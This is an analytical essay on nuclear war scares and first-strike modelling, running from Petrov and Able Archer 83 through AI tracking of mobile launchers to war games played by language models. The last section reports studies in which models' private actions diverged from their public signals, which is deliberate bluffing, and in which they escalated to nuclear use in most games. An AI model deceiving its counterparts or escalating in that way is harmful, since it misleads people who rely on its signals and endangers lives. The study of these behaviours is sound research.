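On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. Relations were therefore very bad when, on 26 September, the Oko warning satellites raised a false alarm, which Stanislav Petrov dismissed. He later recalled a report of one launch followed by four more. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that the system was new, and that the ground radars had detected nothing. Investigators later blamed the alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

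Miles, who describes the signal as a "mass launch", uses the episode to argue that Soviet commanders did not really expect an attack. The satellites gave them at most 25 minutes' warning, yet the General Staff accepted Petrov's judgment at once. Miles reasons that officers who lived in constant fear of a surprise attack would surely have challenged it. This is a reasonable inference, but even officers who were very worried about war may have dismissed the alarm because they distrusted the satellites. Miles himself remarks on how little confidence Soviet officials had in their own technology.

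### Able Archer 83

Six weeks later, from 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer 83, that year's run of an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. In the script, Soviet-led forces invaded Western Europe and used chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes. The 1983 exercise tested new release procedures and simulated moving forces from normal readiness through several stages to a general alert. The Board heard that some American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

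Able Archer was bound to match some of the signs the KGB was looking for, because it rehearsed NATO's nuclear consultations, which the KGB's February order to London had described as a probable step towards an attack. The KGB catalogue of the following year shows how exercises made this kind of warning difficult. One entry excludes unusual staff activity during large command exercises, while another counts troops kept at increased readiness on the pretext of an exercise.

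Some Soviet forces took unusual precautions. They suspended all flights except reconnaissance from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible available for combat. Some air units went on 30-minute readiness around the clock, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw part of this activity and recommended that American forces not raise their own readiness. He did not know about the wider Soviet fears, and the Board later called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". If American forces had gone on alert in response, Soviet officers would have had a genuine sign of war preparations to report.

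### The dispute over how close war came

The Board concluded that Soviet leaders had come to believe an American first strike was increasingly likely, and that the United States may have inadvertently put relations "on a hair trigger". It was more cautious about the Able Archer exercise, finding that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" that it was cover for an attack, but that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge. American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war. The National Security Archive (2015), which had fought for twelve years to have the report released, presented it as proof that the war scare was real.

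The Board was harsher about American intelligence. In official estimates in May and August 1984, analysts had stated confidently that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, also found it hard to believe that Moscow could fear an American attack, because he knew the idea was preposterous. The Board thought analysts should have judged how likely each plausible explanation was to be true and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Soviet fear might have looked like the less likely explanation in 1984, but if it was real and Washington ignored it, a provocative exercise could have helped start a war. Taking it seriously by mistake would have done little harm.

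Miles disputes much of the Soviet side of this story, arguing that RYAN was still a research project in 1983. The KGB had housed it in a research institute, and its staff did not settle the list of indicators until 1986. A month before Able Archer, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the "central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Wolf's note supports this. The KGB created a division to lead the work only in July 1984, with 50 of the 300 posts it had set aside for RYAN, and in August its experts still expected to revise the indicators. In *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, Colom Piella (2024) also drew on Stasi files and judged the idea that RYAN played a central role in November 1983 "probably wrong".

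This is hard to reconcile with the account that the Politburo had received monthly scores from the model since 1979. The two accounts may partly describe different systems. The KGB could have had a working program for comparing national strength while still designing another to turn hundreds of indicators into a warning. Wolf's note is about indicators and does not mention a strength score. Outsiders cannot check this explanation while the Board's sources for the model remain blacked out.

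Miles also found that the Soviet Union's allies watched Able Archer calmly. East German officers knew the script in advance and wrote that its nuclear escalation served the aims of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. A Soviet General Staff officer recalled that his colleagues monitored NATO's nuclear release circuits and believed they would recognise a real order. The Politburo held an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down, but at its meeting on 15 November, just after the exercise, it discussed only domestic matters.

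Miles's argument from timing is less secure. He says the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise script turned to nuclear weapons, when frightened commanders would hardly have relaxed. The Board, however, says the suspension of flights lasted until 10 November. Historians have also disagreed about when the exercise took place. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) reproduces a letter that uses a US Air Force report to correct an account that dated its start to 2 November.

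The East German and Czechoslovak files cannot show what a few men in Moscow were thinking, and most of the KGB's archive remains closed. The Soviet witnesses are not entirely reliable either. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior figure on the General Staff, said in 1991 that "war was not considered imminent" and accused Gordievsky of inventing stories to impress the West. But the Board cites a report that Akhromeyev had called war "imminent" in 1984.

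Miles still has the better case on Able Archer. No known document shows that Soviet leaders considered a pre-emptive strike that week, and there is good evidence that their intelligence services understood the exercise. The Board's case is stronger on the surrounding years of suspicion, which led Soviet commanders to shorten launch times and rehearse responses to a surprise attack. The feedback between headquarters and the London residency is well documented, but there is little documentation of how it influenced the Politburo. Gordievsky himself later said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the warning system seriously.

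### Perimeter and the fear of decapitation

More specifically, Soviet leaders had reason to fear that a first strike might kill them before they could order retaliation. Strategists call this decapitation. The Board believed that at most three political leaders could authorise a nuclear launch, and that after confirming an attack they might have no more than ten minutes to decide. If they failed to act, crews would lack the codes to launch. The leaders were also old and ill, and three general secretaries died between November 1982 and March 1985.

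The Pershing II, an American missile due to arrive in West Germany at the end of 1983, made this fear worse. The Soviets calculated that it would cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. The Board pointed out that the missile's range of 1,800 kilometres was too short to reach Moscow from its planned bases. But Soviet planners had to act on what they believed, and Soviet-bloc sources put the range at 2,500 kilometres.

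Perimeter was a way to retaliate even if the leadership was dead. Soviet engineers had begun work on it in 1974, so the Pershings did not prompt it, though they made it look more necessary. The engineers ran a full test in November 1984, and the system went on duty in early 1985. In a crisis, the leadership could switch it on, which gave advance permission to retaliate. A small crew of officers in a deep bunker were then to launch special command rockets if they lost contact with the General Staff and sensors for light, shock waves, radiation and ground tremors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The rockets would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

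According to its builders, Perimeter required officers in the bunker to carry out the launch. This kept humans in the loop, but the officers were junior, had no contact with their superiors and had very little information. Soviet designers also considered a fully automatic version. Western writers often call Perimeter the "Dead Hand" and describe it as a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself.

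Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, argued that it made war less likely. A leader who received an unclear alarm could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack proved real. Without it, he might never be able to launch if he didn't launch at once. Schelling saw the same benefit in protecting bombers. But Perimeter could do little to discourage an American decapitation strike, because the Soviet Union kept it secret. The public learned of it only in 1993.

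### RAND's automated war game

American analysts were also using computers in the same years to study how a nuclear war might begin. Around 1980 the Pentagon asked the RAND Corporation for something better than the existing war games and simulations. Games with human players took so long that analysts could try only a few scenarios, and the standard simulations of nuclear exchanges left out the leaders' decisions. RAND set up its Strategy Assessment Center to combine war games with simulations.

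In the Center's game, a program called the Red Agent made decisions for the Soviet Union and a Blue Agent made them for the United States. People could take over either side. Other programs represented third countries and calculated the results of the fighting. At each decision point, an agent assessed the state of the war, chose whether to escalate, hold or seek an end to the fighting, and picked a suitable war plan. The agents followed rules that analysts had written in a language close enough to English for a military officer to read, so users could trace why an agent had escalated.

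The analysts also wrote several versions of the Soviet and American leaderships, nicknamed Ivan and Sam. One Ivan might be more willing to take risks than another. Running the same crisis with different versions showed how far the outcome depended on assumptions about the enemy's character. VRYAN, as the Board describes it, had no equivalent. It assumed only that a stronger America might attack, and it produced a single number. But RAND's Ivans were still American guesses about Soviet leaders, and repeated runs could not show whether any of those guesses was right.

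RAND supplied the system to several defence offices and military colleges in the later 1980s. They were mainly interested in its simulation of combat, which RAND developed into a model that the Pentagon used for decades. The programs that stood in for national leaders were used much less and eventually dropped. Nothing in the public record shows that a president or commander consulted them in a crisis, or that anyone used their results to argue for a first strike.

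## Calculating a disarming strike: the 2006 model and AI tracking since

In *The End of MAD?*, the American political scientists Lieber and Press (2006) modelled the kind of attack that Soviet leaders had feared in the 1980s. Their model counted warheads and targets, which the KGB's VRYAN model did not. They argued that the United States was close to nuclear primacy, the ability to destroy a rival's long-range nuclear weapons in a first strike. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side could still destroy the other after absorbing such a strike. Lieber and Press thought MAD was ending because American weapons had steadily improved while Russia's force had decayed and China's had modernised very slowly.

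### The arithmetic of the strike

The 2006 model simulated an attack on Russia with 2,890 nuclear weapons against 799 targets, an average of about 3.6 per target. Planners assign several warheads to one target because any single warhead may fail or miss.

Models of this kind usually begin with one warhead and one missile silo. The warhead's explosive power and the silo's strength determine a lethal radius, R, within which the explosion destroys the silo. Engineers express accuracy as the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point in which half of the warheads would land. The chance that a working warhead lands within R of the silo is 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²). The kill probability is this chance multiplied by the chance that the missile and warhead work.

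Suppose, for illustration, that R is 200 metres, the CEP is 100 metres and 80 percent of the missiles work. A working warhead then has a 94 percent chance of landing close enough, so the kill probability is 75 percent. If warheads fail independently, each additional warhead per silo destroys, on average, three quarters of the silos still standing.

| Warheads per silo | Chance that a given silo survives | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none survives |
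|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25 | almost zero |
| 2 | 6.3% | 6.3 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 1.6 | 21% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.4 | 68% |

Accuracy matters more than explosive power in this formula. Halving the CEP has the same effect as doubling the lethal radius, which would take a bomb about eight times as powerful. With a CEP of 50 metres, a working warhead would almost certainly destroy the silo, so only missile failures would limit the attack. The table's results also depend heavily on warheads failing independently. If a shared defect disables every warhead of one type, four of them aimed at a silo do no better than one. Lieber and Press varied the accuracy and reliability of American weapons to see how much their result changed.

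### The assumption about warning

This arithmetic applies only if the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive. In the scenario Lieber and Press modelled, the United States attacks without warning, while Russia's submarines are in port, its bombers are on a few runways and its mobile missiles are in their garrisons. They judged that Russia's early-warning system would probably not give its leaders enough time to retaliate. They conceded that a strike during a crisis, with Russia's arsenal on alert, would probably fail.

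*The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007) is an exchange between Lieber and Press and three critics. One critic, James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School, thought the assumption about warning predetermined the result of the calculation. He also doubted that a president would ever have both a reason to attack and the opportunity. The attack might work in calm times, when nobody would have a good enough reason to order it. A president might have a reason in a crisis, but by then Russia would have sent submarines to sea and moved its launchers out of their garrisons.

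Lieber and Press replied in the same exchange that great powers rarely leave their forces open to surprise, and that Russia was especially unlikely to do so after Germany caught it unprepared in June 1941. They also expected dispersal to offer less protection as the United States got better at tracking submarines and launchers. China's long-range force was then so small that alerting it would have made little difference. Wirtz's remedy has another drawback, which neither side discussed at length. A country that relies on dispersing its weapons in a crisis must appear to prepare for an attack just when its rival is most suspicious.

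The critics and the modellers also disagreed about how many surviving weapons it takes to deter an attack. Tom Sauer, a Belgian political scientist, thought one accurate and invulnerable weapon was enough, because no likely American goal would be worth a major city. Lieber and Press replied that governments had risked far more than a city in both world wars. They also pointed to the 1950s, when the United States planned an enormous nuclear attack on the communist bloc if a Soviet invasion of Europe appeared imminent, although American leaders were never certain of escaping retaliation. Those leaders dropped the plan when they came to expect the loss of several cities.

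The world wars are weaker evidence than the 1950s, since the leaders who went to war in 1914 did not know how heavy their losses would be. A president considering a nuclear strike would have a much clearer idea. Wirtz cited an estimate that 100 one-megaton Soviet warheads, aimed to kill as many people as possible, would promptly kill between 25 and 66 million Americans. He expected the American attack itself to cause roughly 25 million Russian deaths and injuries.

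### Reactions in Russia and China

Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, described sharp and widespread criticism in Russia of the American claim. Three technical experts, Victor Esin, Vladimir Dvorkin and Pavel Podvig, thought Lieber and Press had exaggerated the decay of Russia's arsenal and early-warning system. The objection was serious because the modeled attack left so little margin for error. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), a post on a website about Russian nuclear forces, stressed that Lieber and Press claimed the United States could destroy every Russian strategic launcher. A few extra minutes of warning might have prevented that.

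Other Russians were more interested in why the article had appeared. Yegor Gaidar, a former prime minister, called it a provocation that could weaken Russia's pro-Western liberals. The strategist Sergey Karaganov suspected an attempt to trick Russia into wasting money on weapons, or to show China how weak its partner was. A retired general, Leonid Ivashov, said American primacy was a fiction for now but could become real if Russia neglected its defences. According to Safranchuk, many commentators took the article, written by two professors, as a test of Russia by the American political and defence establishment.

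Lieber and Press thought the official response supported their view that Russia would build up its forces. They cited President Vladimir Putin's promise to raise defence spending, his complaint about American plans for "destabilizing weapons", and a suggestion by the defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, that Russia leave the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. These statements show that Russian leaders were worried about American weapons, but not that the article changed any decision, since Moscow had plenty of reason to object to the weapons and missile defences themselves.

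Chinese experts complained that Washington refused to say whether it accepted mutual vulnerability, the condition in which each country could devastate the other. Glaser and Fetter (2016) quote one as responding that if the United States could not answer so simple a question, "something must be seriously wrong in the relationship". Sauer had predicted that neither Russia nor China would do much to close the gap, partly because they did not see the United States as a threat. He put China's arsenal at 80 to 130 weapons, only 30 of them with intercontinental range. The arsenal has since grown more than fourfold. Lieber and Press had warned of a Chinese build-up, and their forecast was more accurate than Sauer's, although American targeting is only one possible reason for the growth.

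### China's reliance on uncertainty

China had lived with a vulnerable arsenal for decades. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar of nuclear strategy, used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to test Chinese forces against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. He found that China's ability to retaliate had always been "far from assured" and concluded that China set a very low standard for effective deterrence. The Belfer Center's announcement of his Harvard talk, *Merits of Uncertainty*, links this to a Chinese belief in the taboo against using nuclear weapons and to leaders who valued political control of the weapons above the weapons' survival.

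The strategy still has a logic. Wu, in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, called it "first strike uncertainty", which means keeping the other side unsure whether a disarming strike would succeed completely. Suppose China has 30 long-range missiles and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average 1.5 missiles survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the 30th power, or about 21 percent. The attacker would face roughly a four in five chance of some retaliation. That is probably enough if Sauer is right about how little it takes to deter an attack.

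Wu added that the uncertainty has to be high enough to deter a strike, and a small force can lose that uncertainty quickly. If better tracking raises the chance of destroying each missile from 95 to 99 percent, the chance that none of the 30 survives rises from 21 to 74 percent. A modest technical improvement could therefore lead a desperate government to consider a strike that would have been reckless before.

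### Tracking mobile launchers

Accurate warheads made silos vulnerable long ago, which is why Russia and China carry many of their missiles on large trucks. An attacker has to find each truck, identify it as a launcher, track it and hit it before it gets away. In the late 1980s American researchers tried to automate part of this work. Their Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment used expert systems, an older kind of AI, to turn reconnaissance data into plans for B-2 bombers to attack Soviet mobile missiles. The RAND study *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) examined what newer AI could add.

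Finding a mobile launcher depends mainly on having a sensor in the right place. Crews can drive at night or under cloud, stop beneath a bridge or wait in a tunnel. Radar satellites work in the dark and through cloud, but they have to pass overhead. AI can help operators decide where to point their sensors, but it can't detect a launcher on a road that no sensor covers.

AI helps most with identification. In an interview with 80,000 Hours alongside Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said the United States probably already collects more data on launchers than its analysts can process. Parades in Beijing have provided plenty of photographs for training a recognition program. Suppose 100 launchers share the roads with 100,000 ordinary trucks. A program that recognises 99 percent of launchers, and mistakes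 0.1 percent of other trucks for them, would flag 99 launchers and about 100 ordinary trucks. That is too many false alarms to justify a strike, but analysts could check 200 images far more quickly than 100,000.

Following the launcher is harder. Moving at 40 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 6.7 kilometres of its last known position after ten minutes and within 20 kilometres after half an hour, which makes the search area nine times as large. AI could narrow the search by learning which roads and shelters crews tend to use. American planners tried something similar in the Cold War, combining intelligence on the habits of Soviet missile units with plans to bombard the areas where they might be. But closing long gaps in coverage would require more satellites or drones, whatever software processed their images.

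Even if tracking is perfect, a launcher can move while the weapon is in flight. Geist and Lohn reported RAND's estimates of how many warheads an attacker would need to cover any movement after the last tracking update. For Trident missiles with a ten-minute flight, the estimate was three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could be enough, and conventional weapons might be enough if they were only a few minutes away. The biggest threat would therefore come from combining AI with drones and short-range weapons near the launchers' patrol areas.

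### Tracking submarines

Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar and almost every other signal except sound. Modern ones are so quiet that they have occasionally collided underwater. Winter-Levy described how AI might combine faint signals from sonar, instruments that detect a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar used to look for wakes. Once one of these sensors had detected a submarine, underwater drones could try to follow it.

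Most such drones have limited endurance and cannot communicate far without giving themselves away. A day after escaping, a submarine moving at only 5 knots could be anywhere in an area of about 155,000 square kilometres, slightly larger than England and Wales. Its navy could also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cited a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least another twenty years.

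Submarines have not always had this protection. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy could often track Soviet submarines because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. But an attacker would have to find every submarine at sea at the same moment to carry out a disarming strike. A single submarine that escaped could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

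### The gap between most and all

If a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others, five launchers would survive on average. Even with this extraordinary success rate, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9 percent against each launcher. It would also have to destroy the country's silos, submarines and bombers. If it had a 90 percent chance of destroying all the launchers, and independent 90 percent chances of destroying all the submarines and all the silos, its chance of destroying all three forces would be only 73 percent.

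The assumption of independence is doubtful when one AI system tracks all the launchers. Suppose the system finds every launcher 90 percent of the time, but misses half of them the other 10 percent, when a new kind of camouflage fools it. Each launcher still has a 95 percent chance of being found, and the average number of survivors is still five. But the attacker now has a 90 percent chance of complete success and a 10 percent chance of facing 50 missiles. Reporting only the average would hide the difference between this attack and one in which the chances are independent. The attacker would also struggle to know which of the two it was launching, because it could never rehearse the whole attack against the real forces.

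Decoys make a disarming strike harder. Covering 100 launchers with three large warheads each takes 300 warheads. If the defender adds 200 dummy vehicles that the attacker can't tell from real launchers, the attacker needs 900, more than half of what New START allowed each side to deploy. Netting over roads costs even less than decoys, and the defender can use it without having AI as good as the attacker's.

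A defender can also attack the recognition software. Image classifiers can make gross errors after changes to a picture that are too small for people to notice. At one of the RAND workshops behind Geist and Lohn, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on machine-generated fakes, disagreed because it thought most learning systems were inherently vulnerable to such deception. But a defender that keeps the trick secret reassures only itself, because the attacker may still trust its tracking and strike. Secrecy limited Perimeter's value as a deterrent in a similar way.

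Missile defence could reduce the need for a perfect strike, as Soviet planners had feared in 1983. Defences that could not stop a full attack might still cope with a small, crude retaliation. According to *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a long analysis by pimpale on a personal blog, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If five missiles survived with one warhead each and no decoys, the United States could fire eight interceptors at each warhead. If the interceptors failed independently, the chance that any warhead got through would be less than 1 percent. But if each missile also released nine convincing decoys, the 44 interceptors would face 50 objects.

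### The dispute over AI and retaliation

pimpale makes one of the more detailed cases that AI could enable a disarming strike. The scenario is set in the mid-2030s, when either the United States or China has a large lead in AI and uses it to make the design and production of weapons much cheaper. It attacks without a preceding crisis, so the victim's mobile launchers are still in their garrisons and the attacker has to find only a few submarines at sea. Missiles from submarines near the coast arrive in under ten minutes, whereas the victim's leaders need at least fifteen to assess the attack and order a response. Around 100,000 interceptors in orbit deal with whatever survives. The blog estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI could prepare all this in two to five years.

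This scenario depends on surprise even more than the 2006 one, because the attacker would have to build an enormous amount of equipment without provoking a response. pimpale suggests disguising weapons in orbit as a harmless satellite network, but admits that a spy could expose the plan. A rival that saw tens of thousands of new satellites could put more submarines to sea long before the system was complete. pimpale replies that better AI would let the attacker overcome each countermeasure faster than the defender could invent another. That may be true of software, but experiments, factories and launch sites would still slow the attacker, while a defender can cover a road with netting in an afternoon.

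Lalwani and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that they think deterrence will probably survive, because an attacker has to succeed everywhere at once, while a defender needs only enough surviving weapons to make victory worthless. Attacking the command system instead may also fail. Some bunkers are 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may order retaliation if Britain has been destroyed. They find cyberattacks the hardest danger to assess. AI might find a way into a command network, but an attacker could test its malicious code only on a copy built from incomplete knowledge of the system.

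They also doubt that a president would risk many cities on the belief that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon, since nobody could test the software under real conditions. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly after 1945 to disarm the Soviet Union by force, either. These points offer some reassurance about peacetime, but less about a crisis in which a president already expects an attack and is choosing between two terrible options, because better targeting also lowers the threshold for striking first.

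Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as success. Many academics hold that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons achieves nothing useful if the other 10 percent would get through. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, destroying enough enemy weapons to reduce the harm from retaliation. To its supporters, losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. AI that found 90 percent of a rival's launchers would not change the academics' view of a first strike, but it could matter to a government that believed in damage limitation, and the rival has to plan for that possibility.

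Rapid progress in AI could also undermine the optimistic view. Winter-Levy accepted that temporary windows of vulnerability could open if AI improves faster than states can adapt. He thought a hidden breakthrough was most likely in intelligence analysis, because a country could suddenly learn far more from data it already had, without launching any new satellites. Its rival would see no reason to start building decoys. Armies and governments usually take years to adopt new technology, which should keep most of these windows small, but a rival could not be sure how quickly the other side had adopted it.

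### How fear of tracking changes a rival's forces

AI tracking can be destabilising even if it doesn't work. Geist and Lohn argue that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries believe it can do as on its real abilities. They think a system that almost works may be more dangerous than one that works fully. In RAND's analysis of mobile launchers, the chance to attack would last only minutes, so an attacker that saw an opening would feel pressure to use it. The defender, knowing this, might fire its missiles before it lost them.

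The evidence for this claim is mostly expert judgment from three workshops in 2017, supported by the history of missile defence and an anxious debate in Russian military journals. The claim is also limited because a defender can photograph its own launchers and run its own recognition software on the images, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on guesses about what the enemy can see. But this test can't reveal sensors or methods the defender doesn't know about, and cautious planners will allow for them.

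The simplest response is to build more weapons. Suppose a government wants an average of five launchers to survive an attack. If it expects to lose 90 percent of them, it needs 50. At 95 percent it needs 100, and at 99 percent it needs 500. If its planners expect to lose 99 percent but the true figure is 90, they will build 500 launchers, of which 50 would survive. The rival will see 500 launchers, without knowing how much of the increase came from fear, and start thinking about how to destroy them.

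Something like this has already happened between China and the United States. Talmadge (2019), in *China and Nuclear Weapons*, judged that China's improvements were largely meant to help its small arsenal survive an attack and did not appear to signal a move away from its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The improvements still caused anxiety in Washington. Russia and China, in turn, fear that the methods American researchers are developing to find North Korean launchers will eventually work against their own.

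Adopting launch on warning is quicker than building more weapons. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, warned that threats to China's ability to retaliate could push it to do either. Geist and Lohn saw signs of a similar shift in Russia. They thought worries about the safety of its mobile missiles had contributed to its decision to invest again in large silo-based missiles, which it would probably have to fire during an attack to be sure of using them. Either country would then risk launching on a false alarm in order to protect itself against a tracking system that might not work.

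Some cheaper responses reduce safety. Winter-Levy pointed out that crews who drive launchers faster to escape tracking will have more accidents. A government that fears an attack on its command network may let junior officers launch without further orders, and one that fears its messages will be intercepted may communicate with its forces less often. These steps make retaliation more likely to succeed, but they make it harder to stop an unintended launch.

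Geist and Lohn suggested a verifiable agreement to keep weapons suited to a disarming strike a certain distance from mobile launchers. This would not address long-range missiles or submarines, but inspectors could check compliance, which they could hardly do with a limit on image-recognition software.

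## War games played by language models, and what their results can justify

A count of the missiles that a first strike would destroy leaves out how the rival's leaders would behave before and after it. Around 1980, RAND tried to simulate such behavior with programs that played Soviet and American leaders. Researchers now use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in the same role. A language model can play one crisis hundreds of times and write out reasons for every move. Someone could easily present the results as evidence that a rival was about to attack or that striking first would work.

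### Payne's tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 war games in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had each pair of models play six games and each model play one game against a copy of itself. The games took 329 turns in all.

The two countries were fictional but resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 warheads to State Beta's 347, while Beta had 140 army divisions to Alpha's 16. The crisis came from one of seven scenarios, including a test of an alliance, a race for rare minerals and a warning that the other side was about to attack.

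The models chose their actions from a list of 30, which Payne adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. The list runs from complete surrender through diplomatic protests, sanctions and conventional war to nuclear attacks on cities. Payne gave each action a value, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with 450 for a tactical nuclear strike on a military target. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their values.

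On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once. By recording signals and actions separately, Payne could measure bluffing. GPT-5.2's actions roughly matched its signals 75 percent of the time, Claude's 72 percent and Gemini's 50 percent. Claude's actions usually matched its signals at low levels of escalation, but near the nuclear threshold they went further than its signals in 70 percent of its moves.

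Payne also added accidents. Each move at the nuclear levels had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming an action one to three steps higher, and only the side that made the move knew the change was accidental.

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), and the level of threatening a strategic attack in 76 percent.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
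|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached tactical use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached strategic threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

News coverage often simplified the 95 percent figure. Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) reported that the models had decided to deploy nuclear weapons in 95 percent of scenarios. King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), used the same figure for signalling, which is milder. Both sides also made nuclear threats or preparations in 95 percent of games.

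Payne counts every option scored 450 or higher as tactical nuclear use, including two, at 850 and 950, that are threats against cities. He mentions three strategic threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the 95 percent of games counted as tactical use may include one in which no nuclear weapon was used. All-out nuclear war, scored 1,000, occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lesser option that the accident rule raised to 1,000.

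Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn maximum. In the other 12, the side holding more territory after 12 to 20 turns won. GPT-5.2 escalated to tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. On the last turn of a game over minerals, it was behind, reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. In several similar games, Claude had been ahead and had taken GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness.

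Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the story that came with it. The scenarios with deadlines included an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, threats that might have made any player more aggressive.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 moves at the nuclear levels.

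### How much the rules explain

The scoring partly explains these results. On each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points ended the game. A model that conceded therefore lost territory. Military forces did wear down during play, but there was no penalty for killing civilians or destroying cities. A model that refused to concede was mostly playing to win.

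One scenario pushed the models strongly towards striking first. Payne told them that intelligence showed the opponent preparing a massive nuclear strike, that the side striking first "will likely survive and dominate", and that failing to pre-empt "means certain destruction". He apparently gave both sides this briefing, which builds Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack into the game. Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn of one such game. In another, Claude noted that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate, began by returning its forces to their starting positions, and eventually won.

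Dustin League and William Dawson got very different results with looser rules in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them set their own goals and write their own moves. The players avoided war, although they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. Giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons didn't change this, but when that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The researchers ran only a few games of each kind. They changed Payne's design in two ways, by leaving goals open and by dropping the menu of options, and they say they do not know which change mattered.

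They suggest that goals drive escalation, but they also quote a different explanation from Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training text that is full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy and has relatively little about calming a crisis. Payne considers a similar explanation, since much Cold War writing treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Both explanations could be true, because a model may learn the possible moves from its training text and choose among them according to its goal.

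Payne anticipates the objection that his Cold War setting primed the models. He replies that they behaved very differently from one another after reading identical prompts, and that each kept its habits whichever country it played. He also thinks some historical grounding is useful, because policymakers would learn less from a crisis unlike any in history. But the differences between the models don't show that any of them would use nuclear weapons as often if the rules stopped rewarding escalation.

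The models also have nothing to lose. A critic quoted by Common Dreams said they may not understand "stakes" as people do. Payne partly agrees. He suggests that fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that a model can reason about nuclear war without feeling any. He also says human restraint may be weaker than it looks, because luck may partly explain why no great-power crisis in eighty years has led to nuclear use. If fear does restrain real leaders, a model playing a rival's president will strike more readily than the real one would, and a planner who relies on it will overestimate the need to strike first.

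### Earlier tests and newer models

Payne's results fit a pattern first seen in smaller studies. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run invented countries. All five escalated, and most chose violent or nuclear actions on rare occasions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises that work and reports that Xu and colleagues found much the same in 2025 with 12 newer models. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

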